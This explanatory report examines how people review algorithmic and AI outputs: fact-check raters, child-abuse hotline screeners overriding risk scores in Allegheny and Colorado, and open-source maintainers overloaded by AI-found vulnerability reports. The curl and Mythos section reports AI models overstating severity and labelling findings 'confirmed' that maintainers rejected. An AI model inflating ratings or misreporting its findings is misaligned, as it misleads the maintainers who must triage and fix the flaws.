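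Experienced raters could presumably find good sources themselves, so the model's searches added little. Its verdicts could still mislead them, and since more of their own judgements were now correct, there were more that a wrong verdict could change for the worse. Weaker raters may also have dropped out between rounds, which would make the improvement look larger than it was for any one person. Either way, a workflow that tested well with new staff could work poorly for the same team six months later.

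Most methods of learning to defer assume that a person's accuracy stays the same. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou and Wynn, 2026) drops that assumption and lets the routing depend on the expert's recent accuracy, so a reviewer would get fewer cases when tired and more when improving. The method outperformed earlier ones on image classification, medical diagnosis and hate speech. But it needs quick feedback on whether the expert was right, and in fact-checking that feedback may take months or never come.

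### Making corrections harder

Reviewers also respond to how much work it takes to disagree. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 people to check figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from companies' greenhouse gas emissions reports. Participants saw a table from a report and had to say whether a suggested value was correct. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves and planted errors in some. Half the participants only had to mark a wrong value as incorrect, while the other half also had to type the right one.

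Participants who had to type a correction let more errors through, but they also rejected fewer correct values. The extra work made them more reluctant to reject suggestions, whether or not they had good reason. Their overall accuracy was no worse, at 68% compared with 66% for the others, and the difference disappeared when Beck and colleagues adjusted for participants' characteristics.

Whether that reluctance is acceptable depends on which mistake does more harm. If a missed error would go into a published report, the researchers suggest having one group judge whether each value is right and another supply the corrections. The first group then has no reason to let an error pass to avoid typing a correction.

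The kind of error mattered far more than the typing. Participants caught 82% of the values with a mistyped or invented number and about 77% of those copied from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of the errors they could spot only by understanding the accounting rules. Reviewers need to know the rules to catch those errors, and a simpler form won't make up for a lack of that knowledge.

Beck and colleagues offered half the participants a £0.75 bonus if they finished in the most accurate 10%, but it had no meaningful effect. Jain and colleagues offered a much larger bonus, equal to a participant's hourly pay, to anyone who got at least 80% right, but people who saw the model's reasoning and verdicts still followed its mistakes.

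A person's attitude to AI was the best predictor of accuracy. The researchers had measured it in a survey a week earlier for just under half the participants. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors and were more accurate overall, though they also rejected more correct values. Whether the first three suggested values were right or wrong made little difference to how participants treated later ones.

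An organisation should be careful about hiring sceptics on this evidence. Four of the suggestions in the seven tables that counted towards the result were wrong, so suspicion was justified. Suppose a sceptic catches 70% of errors and wrongly rejects 20% of correct values, while an enthusiast catches 60% and wrongly rejects 12%. When four suggestions in seven are wrong, the sceptic is right 74% of the time and the enthusiast 72%. When only one in ten is wrong, the sceptic is right 79% of the time and the enthusiast 85%, because the sceptic's additional unnecessary corrections outnumber the additional errors caught.

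The study also had no group that extracted the figures without suggestions, so it can't show whether the AI helped or how many errors people would have made by themselves.

### Trusting the model too much or too little

Agarwal and colleagues found that people followed the model too little, while Jain and colleagues found that seeing its verdicts led people to follow it too much. As with the experiments on doctors, the disagreement comes partly from what each team measured. Agarwal and colleagues compared people's accuracy with the model's. Jain and colleagues looked separately at the sentences the model got wrong. They also found under-reliance on the sentences the model got right, where even participants who saw its reasoning and verdict rejected about one correct answer in seven.

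People also saw different things in the two studies. A score such as 0.95 doesn't explain why a web page that seems to contradict it might be wrong, while a fluent explanation with quotations gives someone a reason to drop a vague doubt. Agarwal and colleagues did not test explanations, so their finding that showing the score adds almost nothing to selective automation doesn't contradict the benefit of evidence in the DeepMind study. When the model is uncertain about a statement, its score gives people little information beyond that uncertainty, but a good quotation may contain the answer.

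The studies also differ in how much human work they used. Jain and colleagues needed about 1,500 individual ratings to get 30 more sentences right in the first round. Their participants completed about 25 ratings an hour, so each additional correct sentence took roughly two hours of work. When GPT-4o's scores were shown, the best policy that Agarwal and colleagues tested took about 20 minutes per additional correct statement, because one person checked each statement and the model was easier to improve on. With GPT-5.6 Sol, it would take around 25 minutes if their estimate for that model is right and each check takes about 45 seconds.

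## Child-abuse hotlines: screeners who override a risk score

Workers who screen calls to a child-abuse hotline rarely learn whether they made the right decision, whereas a newsroom can usually find out eventually whether a statement it checked was true. When a teacher, doctor or neighbour reports a family, the screener writes down the allegation, looks up what the agency already knows about the household, and recommends whether to send an investigator. An unnecessary visit can be traumatic and may be the first step towards a family losing a child. If nobody visits a child who is in danger, the abuse may continue.

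Screeners in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, have used a risk score since August 2016. State law makes the county investigate every report that meets the legal definition of abuse, whatever the score. Screeners decide whether the county investigates the other reports, most of which concern neglect. Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, calculate that the county investigated 44% of these reports between 2010 and 2019.

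### What the Allegheny score predicts

The Allegheny Family Screening Tool estimates how likely a judge is to order a child's removal from home within two years of a hotline report (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2024). The model uses earlier reports about the family and records from the courts, the jail and other county services, but not race. It gives each child a score from 1 to 20, and the screener sees only the highest score in the household.

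Removal is an imperfect measure of abuse. Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, observed and interviewed nine screeners and four supervisors. Some of them said that courts also place children in foster care after conflicts with their parents, and that removal is the wrong response for many families where abuse is a real concern. The first version of the tool also predicted whether anyone would report the child again, an even weaker measure because divorced parents sometimes report each other out of spite. The designers dropped that prediction in 2018. But the score carries information about harm, because children with higher scores are more likely to be hospitalized with injuries.

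### What only the screener knows

The model's score reflects the family's past but not what the caller has just said. One screener complained that the score leaves out the allegation even if it is "Dad killed Mom in front of the kids."

Cheng and colleagues watched screeners use this kind of information. In one case the score was 20, the maximum, mostly because the family had a long history with county services. The screener wanted to close the report because the child was already in custody, so a home visit would achieve nothing. In another case, the tool recommended against investigating a mother who was allegedly withholding her daughter's psychiatric medicine. The screener considered the allegation serious, saw that someone had made a similar report before, and recommended an investigation anyway.

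Screeners also know how the records came about. Private therapy does not appear in the county's data, while a family that uses public clinics may have dozens of entries. A second anonymous call with the same complaint can produce a high score even if an investigator has just visited the family and found nothing wrong.

Many overrides therefore reflect a judgement about whether the child is safe now, rather than disagreement with the model's prediction. To make that judgement, the screeners asked whether there was food in the fridge or whether a parent was using drugs. A screener can accept that a family has a high risk of having a child removed within two years and still think that today's report gives no reason to visit.

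### When an override needs approval

At the extremes, the tool gives a recommendation instead of a number. If the score is above 17 and the household includes a child aged 16 or under, the screener sees a high-risk notice. The default is then to investigate, and a supervisor must approve any decision not to. If the score is below 11 and no child is under 12, a low-risk notice recommends closing the report, but the screener doesn't need approval to investigate. The county has changed the cut-offs over time, but it has consistently made it harder to close a report against the tool's advice than to investigate one against its advice.

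In the first two years, more than a quarter of the children in discretionary reports received the high-risk flag. Supervisors who overrode it had to document their reasons. They overrode it for 21% of the flagged children, according to Cheng and colleagues.

The county has screeners write their recommendation before they run the tool, so the score can't influence their first judgement. But the supervisor, who makes the final decision on every report, sees the score and the screener's recommendation together, and so doesn't judge the report before seeing the score.

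### Seventeen months of faulty scores

From August 2016 to December 2017, a technical fault made some of the scores wrong. Database queries returned zeros in place of nonzero values in a family's records, so the software could treat a family with several earlier reports as having none. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, used the fault to find out whether screeners followed incorrect scores.

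The researchers recalculated the scores from the correct records and compared them with the scores screeners had seen. Most were the same or close, but some families with the same displayed score had different correct scores. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, screeners investigated almost 60% of the families whose score should have been higher and about 30% of the others. If they had gone by the displayed score alone, they would have investigated both groups equally often.

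Screeners also resisted some of the scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all cases with a high-risk flag, but 57% of those flagged by mistake. De-Arteaga and colleagues found no such clear resistance to overestimates when the displayed score was below the top range.

The investigators' later findings suggest that the screeners had good reasons. Among investigated families with displayed scores from 11 to 15, investigators opened a case for services for more than half of those with underestimated scores, compared with 15% of the rest. Investigators don't see the score, so it can't have swayed them directly.

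However, a screener who never looked at the score would produce the same pattern, because the families with underestimated scores had more worrying records. De-Arteaga and colleagues therefore checked whether the tool had changed screeners' decisions. Among cases that qualified for the high-risk flag on the recalculated score, the share investigated rose from 58% before the tool to 71% after it. The overall share of reports investigated stayed at about 45%, but decisions in general followed the score more closely than before, so the screeners hadn't simply ignored the tool.

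Among the cases that warranted the flag, screeners investigated about the same share whatever score they saw, even if it was more than 12 points too low. If the displayed score made no difference, the flag can't explain the rise from 58% to 71%. The fault may by chance have affected more serious cases, which screeners would have investigated without any flag.

### Why this differs from planted errors

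The fault in Allegheny deleted history, so it could only affect families who had some, whereas errors that researchers plant at random affect all kinds of cases equally. Nobody can reproduce the fault for reports made before August 2016, so we can't know how often screeners would have investigated the same kinds of families without a score. The study therefore can't make a comparison like Skitka's between students with and without an aid.

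There is also no right answer to compare the decisions with. A score counts as "wrong" here if it differs from what the model would have calculated with correct data, and that figure is only an estimate. Some of the recalculated scores include details that changed later, such as who the alleged abuser was, although De-Arteaga and colleagues think this mattered less than the zeros.

The study does, however, examine decisions that trained screeners made about actual children. The screeners didn't know that anyone would later analyse how they responded to faulty scores.

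Screeners could also work around the fault easily, because the records with the correct history were on another screen and every screener had experience of reading them without a score. A radiologist given a wrong verdict on an X-ray has no such second source. Even so, screeners seem to have corrected individual cases without realising that the tool was broken. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that screeners might have spotted the fault if the tool had displayed the data behind each score, though this might also have discouraged them from opening the original records.

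This skill may be lost as staff leave. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* found that less experienced hotline screeners' decisions matched the score more closely than those of senior screeners who had made decisions before the tool arrived. That could mean newcomers rely on the score too much, or senior screeners too little. But if another fault occurred in an office where nobody had ever worked without the tool, the 2016 and 2017 results would be a poor guide to what would happen.

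### Racial disparities and accuracy

Over half of the discretionary reports in Allegheny County involve a Black child, although only 13.5% of its population is Black. Cheng and colleagues compared the decisions of screeners and supervisors, who could see the risk score, with a hypothetical policy of investigating every child who scored 15 or more and nobody else.

Shortly before the paper was due to appear, the county told the researchers that their data contained errors, such as identification numbers that several children shared. The researchers reran all their analyses in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022). The table gives both sets of results.

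| | Original data | Corrected data |
|---|---|---|
| Investigated before the tool, Black v white children | 52.5% v 41.2% | 50.5% v 42.7% |
| Investigated by screeners with the tool | 61.8% v 52.8% | 50.2% v 43.1% |
| Investigated if the score alone decided | 71.0% v 51.0% | 67.9% v 50.0% |
| Decisions counted as accurate, screeners with the tool | 46.5% | 50.4% |
| Decisions counted as accurate, score alone | 51.0% | 48.4% |

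On the corrected data, following the score alone would have produced a racial gap of 17.9 percentage points, compared with 7.1 for screeners using the tool. The comparison isn't quite fair, because following the score would have meant investigating about 59% of these children, while the screeners investigated about 47%. But the choice of threshold doesn't explain the difference, because the gap would still have been 11.7 points if the county had investigated only the children with a high-risk flag, about a quarter of the total.

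Most of the workers believed the score was too high for families with a lot of county involvement and too low for families with little, and they adjusted for it. Black families have more involvement on average, so this adjustment narrowed the racial gap, although these workers hadn't set out to do that. Some workers also discounted reports they thought reflected the caller's prejudice.

One objection is that a smaller gap isn't an improvement if it comes from worse decisions. If children in one group are in danger more often, an agency that protects children well will investigate that group more often. The original data seemed to support the objection, since the score alone was 4.5 points more accurate than the screeners. In the corrected data, the screeners were 2 points more accurate than the score, and Stapleton and colleagues no longer draw a conclusion either way.

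The definition of accuracy is a bigger problem than the errors in the data. The researchers counted an investigation as right if the child was removed within two years or the family was reported again within two months, and a decision not to investigate as right if neither happened. This runs into the selective-labels problem. When a screener decides not to investigate despite a high score, the child may stay at home because nobody visited, and the score is then counted as wrong. But families that nobody investigates may also be more likely to be reported again, which would count in the score's favour.

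Rittenhouse and colleagues call the comparison with the score alone "purely theoretical", because the county never meant the tool to work without people. They instead compare decisions before and after the county introduced the tool. Beforehand, reports involving Black children were 10.9 percentage points more likely to lead to an investigation than reports involving white children, and the tool reduced this gap by 3.3 points. The share of reports that screeners closed but that led to a child's removal within six months fell by 22% for white children and 11% for Black children. The share that led to an investigation but no removal fell by about 4% for both groups.

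Two of the three researchers helped build the tool, and the study has no randomised control group. The overall gap widened again in later years, but the reduction lasted among reports with the highest scores, where the tool made the biggest difference.

These findings are compatible with those of Cheng and colleagues. Following a score alone can mean investigating Black families much more often than white families, yet screeners who use the score can still narrow the gap. This can happen if the score leads them to investigate high-risk white families they would otherwise have missed, while they continue to override it for other reasons.

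### A randomised trial in Colorado

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025, revised February 2026) tested a similar tool in a large Colorado county. The county's teams of about five social workers meet each weekday morning, read out the new reports and decide unanimously which families to visit. They investigate about 30%. The tool uses the family's history to predict whether a child will be removed from home within two years. As in Allegheny, it doesn't use the new allegation. There was no high-risk default, and the teams were free to ignore the score.

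For 17 months from November 2020, a computer decided at random whether the team could see a family's score. Families kept the same assignment if someone reported them again. The trial covered 4,681 children, and the teams wrote down the score in at least 73% of the cases where they could see it. Grimon and Mills then linked the children to statewide hospital records. Hospitals record injuries whether or not anyone investigated the family, which avoids much of the difficulty of measuring accuracy in Allegheny.

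Children whose scores were available had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, or about 13 per 100 children instead of 17. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 43% fewer to 2% more (p = 0.068), so the result just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. An index that combines injuries with five other signs of possible maltreatment, such as avoidable emergency visits, was 0.05 standard deviations lower (p = 0.046). The researchers had chosen the six signs in advance, but not how to combine them.

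Much of the improvement seems to come from a small number of children. In the control group, 1.5% of children were in the worst 1% of the whole sample, and the tool reduced this by 60%, or about 20 children. Preventing serious harm to 20 children would be well worth the cost of the software, but a result that depends on so few needs to be repeated elsewhere. Removals and repeat reports showed no clear change. Reassuringly, children whose families should have had a score did no better than the control group when the score was temporarily unavailable.

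### Better choices at the same score

The teams investigated about the same share of families at every score, and seeing the score hardly changed this. An earlier version of the paper reported that the tool made teams slightly less likely to investigate as the score rose. Grimon and Mills have withdrawn that finding because it came from 544 children whose cases went to an overflow group that never looked at the tool.

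A score can help without changing how many families a team investigates at each score level. Suppose ten families score 18 and the team has time to investigate three. Without the tool, the team may choose the three with the most alarming calls. With the tool, somebody asks what has changed since the last visit, and the team chooses three different families. The team investigates 30% of the families either way, but the second choice may be better.

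There is some evidence that this happened. Investigators found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited when the team had seen the score, compared with 6% otherwise. When teams had seen the score, the children they decided not to investigate also came to somewhat less harm afterwards. Those teams wrote more often about custody, siblings and changes over time in their notes. Almost all of the benefit came in complicated cases, such as those where the teams expressed uncertainty in their notes. Grimon and Mills think the score saved people the work of piecing together a family's history, so they could concentrate on the new allegation. They can't rule out that seeing any number on the screen would have reminded the teams to think about history.

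*How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Wildeman, 2026) supports part of this account with transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. The caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores and ignored those in the middle. When they disagreed with a score, they said it put too much weight on the past and lacked context, and they rarely changed their decision to match it.

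This division of information may be why the Colorado teams benefited more than the radiologists who double counted evidence that they and an AI both had. The Colorado teams had access to nearly everything the model used, and also to the allegation, which the model did not have. Grimon and Mills suggest that withholding some information from a model may help when people make the final decision. They say the omission was partly deliberate, because the agency wanted its workers to remember that their own diligence mattered.

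### Would the score have done better alone?

The county couldn't legally let the score determine which children to investigate, so Grimon and Mills simulated that policy. They ranked the control group by score and supposed that the county had investigated the top 30%. When the simulated decision matched the workers' decision, they used what actually happened. For children whom only the workers investigated, they assumed that leaving them alone would have done no harm, which favors the score. For children investigated only in the simulation, they tried a range of assumptions about how much an investigation helps.

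Even with this advantage given to the score, teams using the tool did slightly better than the score alone under realistic assumptions, though the difference could be chance. The paper calls this complementarity. The trial provides evidence that teams did better with the score than without it, but the claim that they also did better than the score alone rests on an inconclusive simulation. A model trained to predict injuries instead of removals might also have performed better against the teams.

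In the simulation, letting the score decide would have meant investigating more Hispanic and low-income children, with no sign that this would have further reduced harm to them. The simulation is consistent with the Allegheny results on this point.

### Who answers for an override

In the Colorado county, nobody had to justify departing from the score, and the teams investigated high-scoring families no more often than before. In Allegheny, where the county investigates by default and a supervisor must approve any exception, investigations of high-scoring families rose. The counties differ in many other ways, but the contrast suggests that the approval rule changed decisions more than the score did. Rittenhouse and colleagues reach a similar view because the largest effects in Allegheny were among reports with a high-risk flag.

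It is harder to say whether an approval rule improves decisions. Grimon and Mills looked at children in Colorado who scored 20 but whom the teams did not investigate. When the teams worked without the tool, these children later suffered about 0.6 standard deviations more harm than average. A rule that forced an investigation would probably have helped some of them. When the teams had the tool, the figure was only 0.1, so they were already finding most of the children such a rule is meant to catch. An approval rule may therefore be most useful where workers would otherwise pay little attention to the score.

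The Allegheny rule also burdens supervisors unevenly. They must record a reason for leaving a flagged family alone, but not for following the flag and sending an investigator to a family that didn't need one. That record may matter a great deal if the child is later hurt. Bernstein's radiologists ordered more unnecessary follow-up when they thought the hospital would keep the AI's warning on file, and supervisors could respond in the same way. The available figures suggest that fear doesn't stop them from disagreeing, since they left between a fifth and a third of flagged cases uninvestigated, depending on the study. Still, the county could ask for a short reason for either decision and tell screeners what happened to the families afterwards, which it did not do during the period that Rittenhouse and colleagues describe.

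### Where the tools stand now

Allegheny County DHS says on its public page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, that the tool is still in use and that the county has helped other places decide whether to adopt one. The official evaluation, *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool* (Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, 2019), found mixed results. As Cheng and colleagues summarise it, decisions to investigate became more accurate, while decisions not to investigate may have become slightly less so. Racial gaps in investigation rates narrowed, but gaps in accuracy may have widened. A separate ethical review commissioned by the county approved of the tool, largely on the grounds that it was more accurate than the alternatives, but the corrected data cast doubt on that argument.

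By 2021, 26 US states had considered predictive tools for child welfare, according to an American Civil Liberties Union survey cited in *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023). Illinois and Los Angeles County dropped commercial products after short trials because they made too many errors and nobody outside the companies could see how they worked. Los Angeles later turned to the team that built the Allegheny tool. Oregon dropped its own tool in 2022.

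On its public page, Allegheny says the score estimates the likelihood of "a child experiencing harm within two years". The model actually predicts removal by a court, which is a narrower outcome and depends partly on what the agency does. The wording could affect overrides, because a supervisor may find it harder to sign one that appears to dismiss a risk of harm than one that questions a prediction of a court's decision.

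## Software vulnerability reports: more findings than people can check

Unlike hotline screeners, who can hand a worrying report to an investigator, open-source software maintainers often have to screen, investigate and fix problems themselves, and many are unpaid volunteers. Strangers using AI models now send some maintainers more reports than they can handle.

A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker could exploit. When someone reports one, a maintainer tries to reproduce it, decides whether it is a vulnerability or an ordinary bug, and judges how severe it is. The maintainer then writes a fix, works out which versions have the flaw, and publishes an advisory with the new release. Confirmed vulnerabilities receive a number in a public catalogue called CVE, which organisations follow to learn what to update.

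In most of the earlier cases, the organisation that employed the reviewers could raise the model's threshold if it produced too many flags. A maintainer cannot do this, because anyone can run any model on public code and send in whatever it finds.

### Cheap to write, slow to check

*An Endless Stream of AI Slop* (2026), a study of how developers discuss the problem, describes AI as making contributions easier to produce while shifting the work of checking their quality onto maintainers. Suppose a project pays $500 for each real vulnerability, and a reporter spends ten minutes getting a model to write a report that has a 5% chance of being right. The reporter can expect to earn $25 from it. If a maintainer needs two hours to establish that a report is wrong, the project loses an average of 38 hours to 19 false reports for every real vulnerability. The reporter has little reason to check first,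 because false reports take up the maintainers' time, not the reporter's.

The best-documented example is curl, a tool that transfers data over the internet and has an estimated thirty billion installations. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, tried several ways of discouraging careless reports, according to the Linux news site LWN. He made reporters declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports people stopped admitting it. He banned offenders, but they could open new accounts the next day. Public shaming helped a little. According to *Copilot or Culprit?* (Liu, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), fewer than 5% of reports were turning out to be vulnerabilities by the time the project stopped paying for them at the end of January 2026.

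AI was also producing good reports at the time. In September 2025 Joshua Rogers, a researcher previously unknown to the project, sent curl a list of more than 200 possible problems, found mostly with an AI code analyser. Stenberg writes on his blog, daniel.haxx.se, that the list led to about 50 fixes and contained remarkably few complete false alarms. In his weekly email of 13 December 2025, he called two of the week's six reports "clearly just AI slop" but said AI tools had found all three vulnerabilities then awaiting publication.

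### From false reports to too many real ones

Fewer reports came in after the bounty closed, but Stenberg warned in February that this might be temporary, since curl had also moved to a different reporting system. In March the project returned to its old platform, HackerOne, without the rewards. By late April, reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, and 15% to 16% of them were real vulnerabilities, a slightly higher share than before AI reports became common.

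Ending the bounty may have driven away people who were only after money, but it probably wasn't the main reason for the improvement. Maintainers of more than 25 other projects told Stenberg in an informal poll that they were seeing the same trend. Liu and colleagues studied 120,918 bug reports of all kinds from 101 projects and likewise found that reports involving AI became more reliable. Among those that maintainers had ruled on, the valid share rose by about five percentage points per quarter.

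The curl maintainers were still overloaded after the quality of reports improved. In May 2026 the project was receiving more than one security report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate. Stenberg, who already worked 50-hour weeks plus late nights, was spending almost all his days on them, and his wife told him for the first time that she was worried about his hours. He wrote in an email on 12 June that 18 confirmed vulnerabilities were awaiting the next release. The project had never had more than a dozen or so before that spring. It then refused all vulnerability reports throughout July so that its maintainers could rest. By November it had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026.

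### When a better filter isn't enough

Accurate reports can be as hard to cope with as false ones. Suppose a team has 40 hours a week for security reports, and needs two hours to dismiss a false report but ten to confirm a real one, fix the flaw and publish the fix.

| | Real reports per week | False reports per week | Hours needed per week | Weeks of work waiting after a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
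| Before AI | 2 | 8 | 36 | No lasting growth |
| Flood of false reports | 2 | 28 | 76 | 47 |
| The same flood with a perfect filter | 2 | 0 | 20 | None |
| Better AI reports | 6 | 4 | 68 | 36 |
| Better AI reports with a perfect filter | 6 | 0 | 60 | 26 |

During the flood of false reports, only 7% are real, and a filter that removes the false ones solves the problem. With better AI, 60% of reports are real, but the team falls behind by 28 hours of work every week. A perfect filter reduces that shortfall to 20 hours, so the backlog still grows while reports arrive at that rate.

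Even before AI, the team in the example would usually have had a queue, because reports come in clusters. In the simplest mathematical model of a queue, a team that is busy 90% of the time has an average of nine reports waiting or in progress, and a team that is busy 95% of the time has 19.

Faghani (2026), in *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation*, states that a backlog is stable only if, in the long run, findings that need repair arrive more slowly than the team can repair them. Faghani also assumes that an overloaded team gets worse at choosing what to fix first, so serious flaws wait behind trivial ones. That is plausible, but the size of the effect in the model was assumed rather than measured.

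A program contains a limited number of flaws, so the backlog of real ones can't grow for ever unless people add more. Faghani therefore distinguishes a temporary surge, in which AI finds flaws accumulated over decades, from the steady stream of flaws in new code. If curl is mostly experiencing a surge, its maintainers may eventually catch up. Stenberg mentions a suggestion that discoveries will level off within a few years, but notes that curl keeps adding flaws along with its fixes and features. Trivial reports have no such limit. In Stenberg's account, models try an almost infinite number of odd combinations of curl's options, and the people running them are eager to treat every unexpected result as a vulnerability.

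### Finders who check first

A finder who checks reports before sending them takes on some of the work that would otherwise fall to the recipients. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that was unusually good at finding vulnerabilities. Anthropic gave selected organisations early access through a programme called Project Glasswing and used the model to run its own scans of open-source software.

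*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes two checks on the model's findings. After one copy of the model reports a flaw, another copy judges whether the flaw is real and important enough to pursue. Professional reviewers then examine the most severe findings before any maintainer hears of them. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) adds that the reviewers, mostly from six outside firms, reproduce each flaw, reassess its severity, look for an existing fix and write the report.

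The table compares the May totals, from that update and Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026), with those on Anthropic's public dashboard (2026). The totals cover findings of every severity and include some by other Claude models.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible vulnerabilities found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Checked by outside firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
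| Share of checked findings judged real | 90.8% | 94.2% |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Of these, reported without the outside check | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| Known to be fixed | 97 | 629 |

The checks protect maintainers from most false alarms, but they create a second queue. In November, the outside firms had not yet reviewed 31,590 of the findings. In June, Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck estimated in *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* that Anthropic would need about 2.4 years to clear its backlog at its pace so far. Meanwhile, other people, including attackers, may find the same flaws.

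Maintainers have a backlog of these reports too. Between the two dates, the number reported rose by about 3,500 and the number fixed by 532. In May, Anthropic said that most reports were still recent, that it was probably missing some fixes, and that several maintainers had asked it to slow down. The share fixed doubled from 6% to 12% by November, which fits the explanation that the reports were recent, but the gap between reports and fixes also widened. Companies that use Anthropic's tools on their own code seem to move much faster, and fixed more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. They do both the scanning and the fixing, so they can stop scanning when they have enough to fix.

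Most reports in the dashboard's total went to maintainers without the outside check, in some cases at the maintainers' request. The 94.2% doesn't cover these reports, and Anthropic warns that they may contain false positives. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* nevertheless states that a human researcher has generally confirmed the finding in each report.

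### Real to a checker, trivial to a maintainer

Anthropic counts a finding as a true positive if the outside firm judges it real, even if someone has already reported it or the maintainer will never fix it. A maintainer may use a stricter standard. When Mythos scanned curl in May, it listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. The curl team accepted one, classed another as an ordinary bug and rejected three because curl's documentation already described the behaviour.

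Curl later joined a free scanning service run by Anthropic, which sent it 45 supposed vulnerabilities on 5 November. *curl on OSS-Scanner*, another post on Stenberg's blog, reports that five were vulnerabilities, 36 were ordinary bugs, three weren't bugs and one was completely wrong. So 41 of the 45 reports (91%) identified a real problem, but only five (11%) identified a vulnerability. The same list can get very different marks depending on whether the reviewer is checking that each problem exists or deciding whether users need a security warning.

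Carlini and colleagues found that human reviewers agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of 198 reports, and were within one level in 98%. *Mythos and Cybersecurity* points out that these figures don't show how often the model flagged harmless code. If the reviewers saw the model's rating before giving their own, automation bias could also have raised the agreement.

A larger sample in May was less favourable. Reviewers checked 1,752 findings that the model had rated high or critical, and judged 62% to be high or critical, 28% to be real but less severe, and 9% not to be real. Maintainers seem to be stricter still. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) found that Claude rated 91.5% of the findings that both it and a maintainer had rated as high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way. These findings aren't a random sample,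 since maintainers usually give a rating only when they publish an advisory.

Maintainers know best how people use their software, but they aren't neutral judges, because a low rating means less urgent work. The curl project has deliberately raised its standard for what counts as a vulnerability during the flood of reports, so the 11% partly reflects the new standard. It still fixes the other problems as ordinary bugs, but users who install only security updates may wait longer for those fixes.

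Another reason Garrity doubts Anthropic's true-positive rate is that in August the company's public ledger showed 245 withdrawn findings and only 202 fixed ones. This evidence is weaker than it looks because, according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), "withdrawn" also covers findings that were already known and entries replaced after an edit. Garrity also found that the ledger's count of fixes was less than half the dashboard's. *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* objects that outsiders have to take the company's figures on trust. Anthropic can't safely publish details of flaws that attackers could still use, but an independent auditor could check a random sample in private.

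These percentages also don't measure how many vulnerabilities the model missed. Mythos found one vulnerability in curl in early May, and by mid-June the curl project had 18 awaiting release. Many of the other 17 were presumably already in the code that Mythos scanned.

### Requiring a test

A project can require each report to include a reproducible test, such as a short program that triggers the problem. Otherwise, the maintainers have to write one themselves. For some kinds of flaw, software can check the result almost perfectly. Carlini and colleagues used a tool that detects illegal memory access when they tested an earlier Claude model on Firefox, and all 112 bugs they reported were real.

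In Liu and colleagues' data, reports had 2.25 times the odds of being valid if the reporter had used AI to reproduce the bug, while using AI to write the report made no clear difference. Careful people may be more likely to produce tests, so the tests may not account for all of the difference in validity. Maintainers rejected 24% of the AI-generated tests, compared with 5% of other tests. A working test also doesn't show that the behaviour matters for security. The 45 findings sent to curl came with tests, but 36 were ordinary bugs.

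Strictly requiring a working demonstration will exclude some real flaws, because a person may correctly spot a mistake in the code without being able to trigger it. Anthropic accepts this risk in its own bounty programme, which has this requirement. A project could reduce the risk by putting reports without a demonstration at the back of the queue instead of rejecting them.

### Duplicates and reputations

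Several people running similar models on the same code will often find the same flaw. Linus Torvalds, who leads the Linux project, said duplicate AI reports had made the project's private security mailing list "almost entirely unmanageable", according to a headline cited in *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (2026). Anthropic had to reduce some of its totals in November after discovering it had reported many flaws more than once.

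Merging duplicate reports saves work without hiding any flaw, provided the reports describe the same flaw. If two flaws cause the same crash, a maintainer who merges the reports may fix one and overlook the other. The number of duplicates is also useful, since an attacker could probably find a flaw that five researchers have found independently.

Reporters can't avoid duplicates if reports are secret. Since 26 October 2026, curl has asked people to report low- and medium-severity vulnerabilities in public, keeping only the more serious ones private. Stenberg hopes outsiders will help assess and fix the publicly reported flaws. He concedes that attackers will have slightly longer to exploit them before users receive the fix.

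Limits based on reputation would let trusted reporters submit freely while restricting newcomers. This would reduce the number of reports, but most people who report a vulnerability to curl are doing so for the first time. A rule that turned newcomers away would have excluded Rogers and his 50 fixes. Capping how many reports a newcomer can have open at once would do less damage, although someone determined to evade the cap could still use several accounts.

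### Letting a model sort the reports

Maintainers could use a model of their own to screen incoming reports. Few appear to do so yet. Liu and colleagues found signs of AI in 3.4% of maintainers' replies in 2026, up from 0.07% in 2024. A model could run the attached test, search for earlier reports of the same flaw and check whether the documentation already covers the behaviour, which would have caught three of the five Mythos findings.

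If the model closes reports by itself, nobody sees the real flaws it rejects. A model prone to the same errors as the finder may also approve the finder's mistakes. It is safer to have the model rank reports and a person check a random sample of those ranked lowest.

Ranking can greatly reduce how long the most serious flaws stay open. Stucke (2026), in *Rethinking Vulnerability Remediation as a Capacity Allocation Problem*, calculates that handling severe problems first would have cut the time critical ones stayed open by 227 days at Apache and 59 days at Mozilla, with no extra staff. But other problems would wait longer, and a serious flaw with a low rating might wait longest. Inflated ratings also make ranking less useful, and Stenberg complained during the bounty years that every report was labelled critical.

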